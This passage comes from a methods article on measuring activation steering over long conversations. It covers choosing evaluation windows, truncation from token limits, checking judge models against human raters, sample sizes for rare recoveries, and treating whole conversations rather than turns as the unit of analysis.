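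The same could be true of any vector whose strength a researcher has tuned on first replies. She should tune on whole conversations and test on different ones. Every method in the comparison, including the written prompt, should get a similar amount of tuning.

### Windows, token limits and missing text

Over the last five turns, Qwen's steered role succeeded 13.3 percentage points more often than the prompted one (p = 0.044). Sampedro Mazon and colleagues call this lead only suggestive, because they chose the window after seeing the first results. Thirty turns contain six separate windows of five. If these were independent and the methods were equally good, the chance that at least one window would give p below 0.05 is

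1 − 0.95⁶ = 26 per cent

Real windows from the same conversations are correlated, which lowers this chance. But a researcher can raise it by choosing where a window starts and how long it is. She should specify the window in advance or test a window chosen after seeing the results on fresh conversations.

Token limits cut off late recoveries. If half of all restarts come after token 300, a test with a 300-token limit will measure a true rate of 3.8 per cent as 1.9 per cent. Limits can also affect the conditions unequally. In turns 21 to 30 of the Qwen conversations, 35.0 per cent of prompted replies reached the limit of 512 tokens, compared with 8.9 per cent of steered ones. All of these counted as failures, so prompting could not have succeeded in more than 65 per cent of those turns. Steering's late lead was still 14.6 points without the cut-off replies, so the limit doesn't explain it.

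Dropping replies, however, leaves a sample that is no longer representative. Suppose that at turn 20 the sea appears in 60 of 100 conversations, is absent from 20, and the other 20 have fallen into loops. A researcher who drops the loops will report that 75 per cent still show the effect. The true figure could be from 60 to 80 per cent, depending on what the looping conversations would otherwise have contained. Reporting all three counts lets readers work out this range.

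### Check the judge on the texts that matter

McKenzie and colleagues had to abandon their measure of unannounced recoveries because a human rater gave an average of 3.3 out of 10 to answers that the judge had scored 8 or more. Part of that gap is expected, because answers selected for a high score from one rater usually get a lower score from another. If judge and human scores both averaged 3, with a standard deviation of 2.5 and a correlation of 0.58, answers that the judge scored 8 would average about 5.9 from the human. The actual average of 3.3 was well below that, and some of the answers could not have been recoveries because they had never gone off topic.

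Judges can track some gradual changes well. In *ConvoDrift* (2026), a dataset of conversations whose tone shifts, Gemini 3 Flash used the same guidelines as the human annotators. Its agreement with their majority vote was 0.89 on whether the tone had drifted and 0.93 on the direction, where 1 is perfect. A change of tone may be easier to define than a recovery, which requires the judge to establish that the text went wrong and then improved.

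Reliability also varies with what the judge scores. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.93 between a panel of judge models and human scores on 180 answers. The annotators did not know the model, the steering strength or the automated score. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.58 between the judge in AxBench, a steering benchmark, and human raters. The raters correlated at 0.57 with one another, so the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed among themselves. The 20-turn test used AxBench's judging prompts with a different judge model.

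In the validation for the 20-turn test, the judge's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.55 for the concept but 0.19 for fluency. The human raters gave 77 per cent of answers the top mark for fluency, which left little variation to correlate. Still, the fluency score separates breakdown from persistence. That validation used single answers of up to 128 tokens. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues also checked their judge only on single answers, with one rater and 50 pairs.

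Checking the judge on early turns probably overstates how well it does on later ones. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), the judge's ratings of analogy quality correlated with people's at 0.66 overall but at 0.50 for Llama-3.1-8B, the model on which steering had a weak effect. Raters find it harder to agree on the order of answers when the answers differ less, as they do in late turns when the effect is fading.

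Even a very accurate judge can distort a rare outcome. Suppose it detects 90 per cent of recoveries and wrongly reports one in 1 per cent of the other answers. If 3.8 per cent of answers recover, it will report

0.9 × 3.8% + 0.01 × 96.2% = 4.4%

If only 1 per cent recover, it will report 1.9 per cent, and more than half of the reported recoveries will be false alarms. A nearly fourfold difference in actual recovery rates will then appear as little more than a twofold difference.

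To validate the judge, the researcher should have human raters score a sample of answers from early and late turns, every condition, and both low and high judge scores. The raters should not know an answer's turn, condition or judge score. The sample also needs enough answers that the judge marked as recoveries to estimate how many of them are real.

### How many answers are enough

Small tests often miss rare recoveries altogether. If 3.8 per cent of answers restart and improve, as in Llama-3.3-70B, the probability that n independent answers contain none is

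(1 − 0.038)ⁿ

If a model recovers in 3.8 per cent of answers, the chance of seeing no recoveries is 0.14 in a test of 50 answers and 0.02 in a test of 100. A test needs 78 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one recovery. If none appears in 100 answers, the true rate could still be nearly 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

Comparing two rates takes far more. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5 per cent level, two-sided, the number of answers in each condition is approximately

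n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For 3.8 and 1 per cent, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0366 + 0.0099) / 0.028² ≈ 465 per group. This is slightly too low because the second group would contain only about five recoveries, and a standard correction for small counts raises it to about 535. Without that correction, the false alarms in the previous example would raise the number from 465 to about 765.

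The same formula shows how large the other experiments on restarts had to be:

| Rates compared | Source of the difference | Answers per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 31.7% and 7.4% | An instruction to get back on track | 38 |
| 3.8% and 1% | A large model and a smaller one | 465 |
| 7.4% and 5.5% | Ablating 26 features, all restarts | 2,600 |
| 3.8% and 2.8% | Ablating 26 features, restarts that improved | 5,000 |

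McKenzie and colleagues used almost 4,900 answers per condition for the ablation, close to the number required in the last row. With 500, they would probably have found no clear effect.

### Count conversations, not turns

These calculations assume that the answers are independent, but turns of the same conversation are not, because each reply goes into the context of the next. If the model stops mentioning the sea at turn 8, it probably won't mention the sea at turn 9 either, so the second reply adds little information.

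The loss depends on how similar the turns are. With m turns per conversation and an average correlation r between them, the researcher divides the number of turns by

1 + (m − 1) · r

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues had 18 conversations of 30 turns in each condition, or 540 turns. If the correlation r between turns in the same conversation were 0.3, those turns would be worth about 56 independent ones (540 / 9.7) for estimating an average. Running more conversations would help much more than lengthening them, which would add little.

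One study tested for fading by fitting a straight line to each conversation's scores and subtracting the slope of the matched conversation with the role prompt. This gave 18 differences per comparison. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks such differences by size, ignoring their signs, and checks whether the positive ones rank higher or lower than chance would produce. With only five differences, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2⁵ = 0.06, so even a very large effect could not reach the 5 per cent significance level.

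The confidence intervals were calculated by drawing whole conversations at random, with replacement, and recalculating the average many times. Resampling single turns would have made the intervals too narrow. The same rule applies to other groups of related data. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* resamples whole concepts because answers about one concept resemble each other. *From Geometry to Behavior* averages 1,318 human ratings into 90 values before calculating correlations because many of the ratings concern the same text.

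Eighteen conversations were too few to distinguish a steering vector that prevents fading from one that has no effect on it. In Qwen, the steered role declined by 0.0037 points less per turn than the prompted one, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.0013 to 0.0087. The prompted role lost 0.18 points between the first five turns and the last five. Over those 25 turns, the upper end of the interval amounts to 0.22 points, which would cancel the whole decline. At the lower end, the steered role would fade slightly faster than the prompted one.

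If most conversations suddenly stop mentioning the sea, a slope describes them poorly, so the researcher should instead compare the turn at which each one stops.

### What each claim needs

Each row of this table adds to the evidence for "It works". The table also applies to an edited fact, with "edited weights" in place of "steering" and without the random vector.

| Claim | Least evidence | Mistake it guards against |
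|---|---|---|
| "It works" | Matched runs without the intervention and with a random vector; separate scores for behaviour and fluency; a judge checked against people | Taking general disturbance or garbled text for the intended effect |
| "It lasts while on" | Scores at every turn, with fixed questions; late questions also asked alone; an interval, based on whole conversations, that rules out a loss larger than a margin set in advance | Taking a small or short test for proof of persistence; taking ordinary decline or harder questions for fading |
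| "It lasts after it stops" | Branches with the intervention off from points set in advance; the same words prefilled into the unaltered model if the claim is about more than the text | Taking a fresh push at every token for an after-effect; taking the model's own words for a lasting internal change |
| "It resists challenge" | The same fixed challenges to an unaltered fact or behaviour that was equally firm beforehand; one challenge that doesn't supply the old answer; the original question again afterwards | Taking general stubbornness for a deep change; taking agreement with the user for a return of the old answer |
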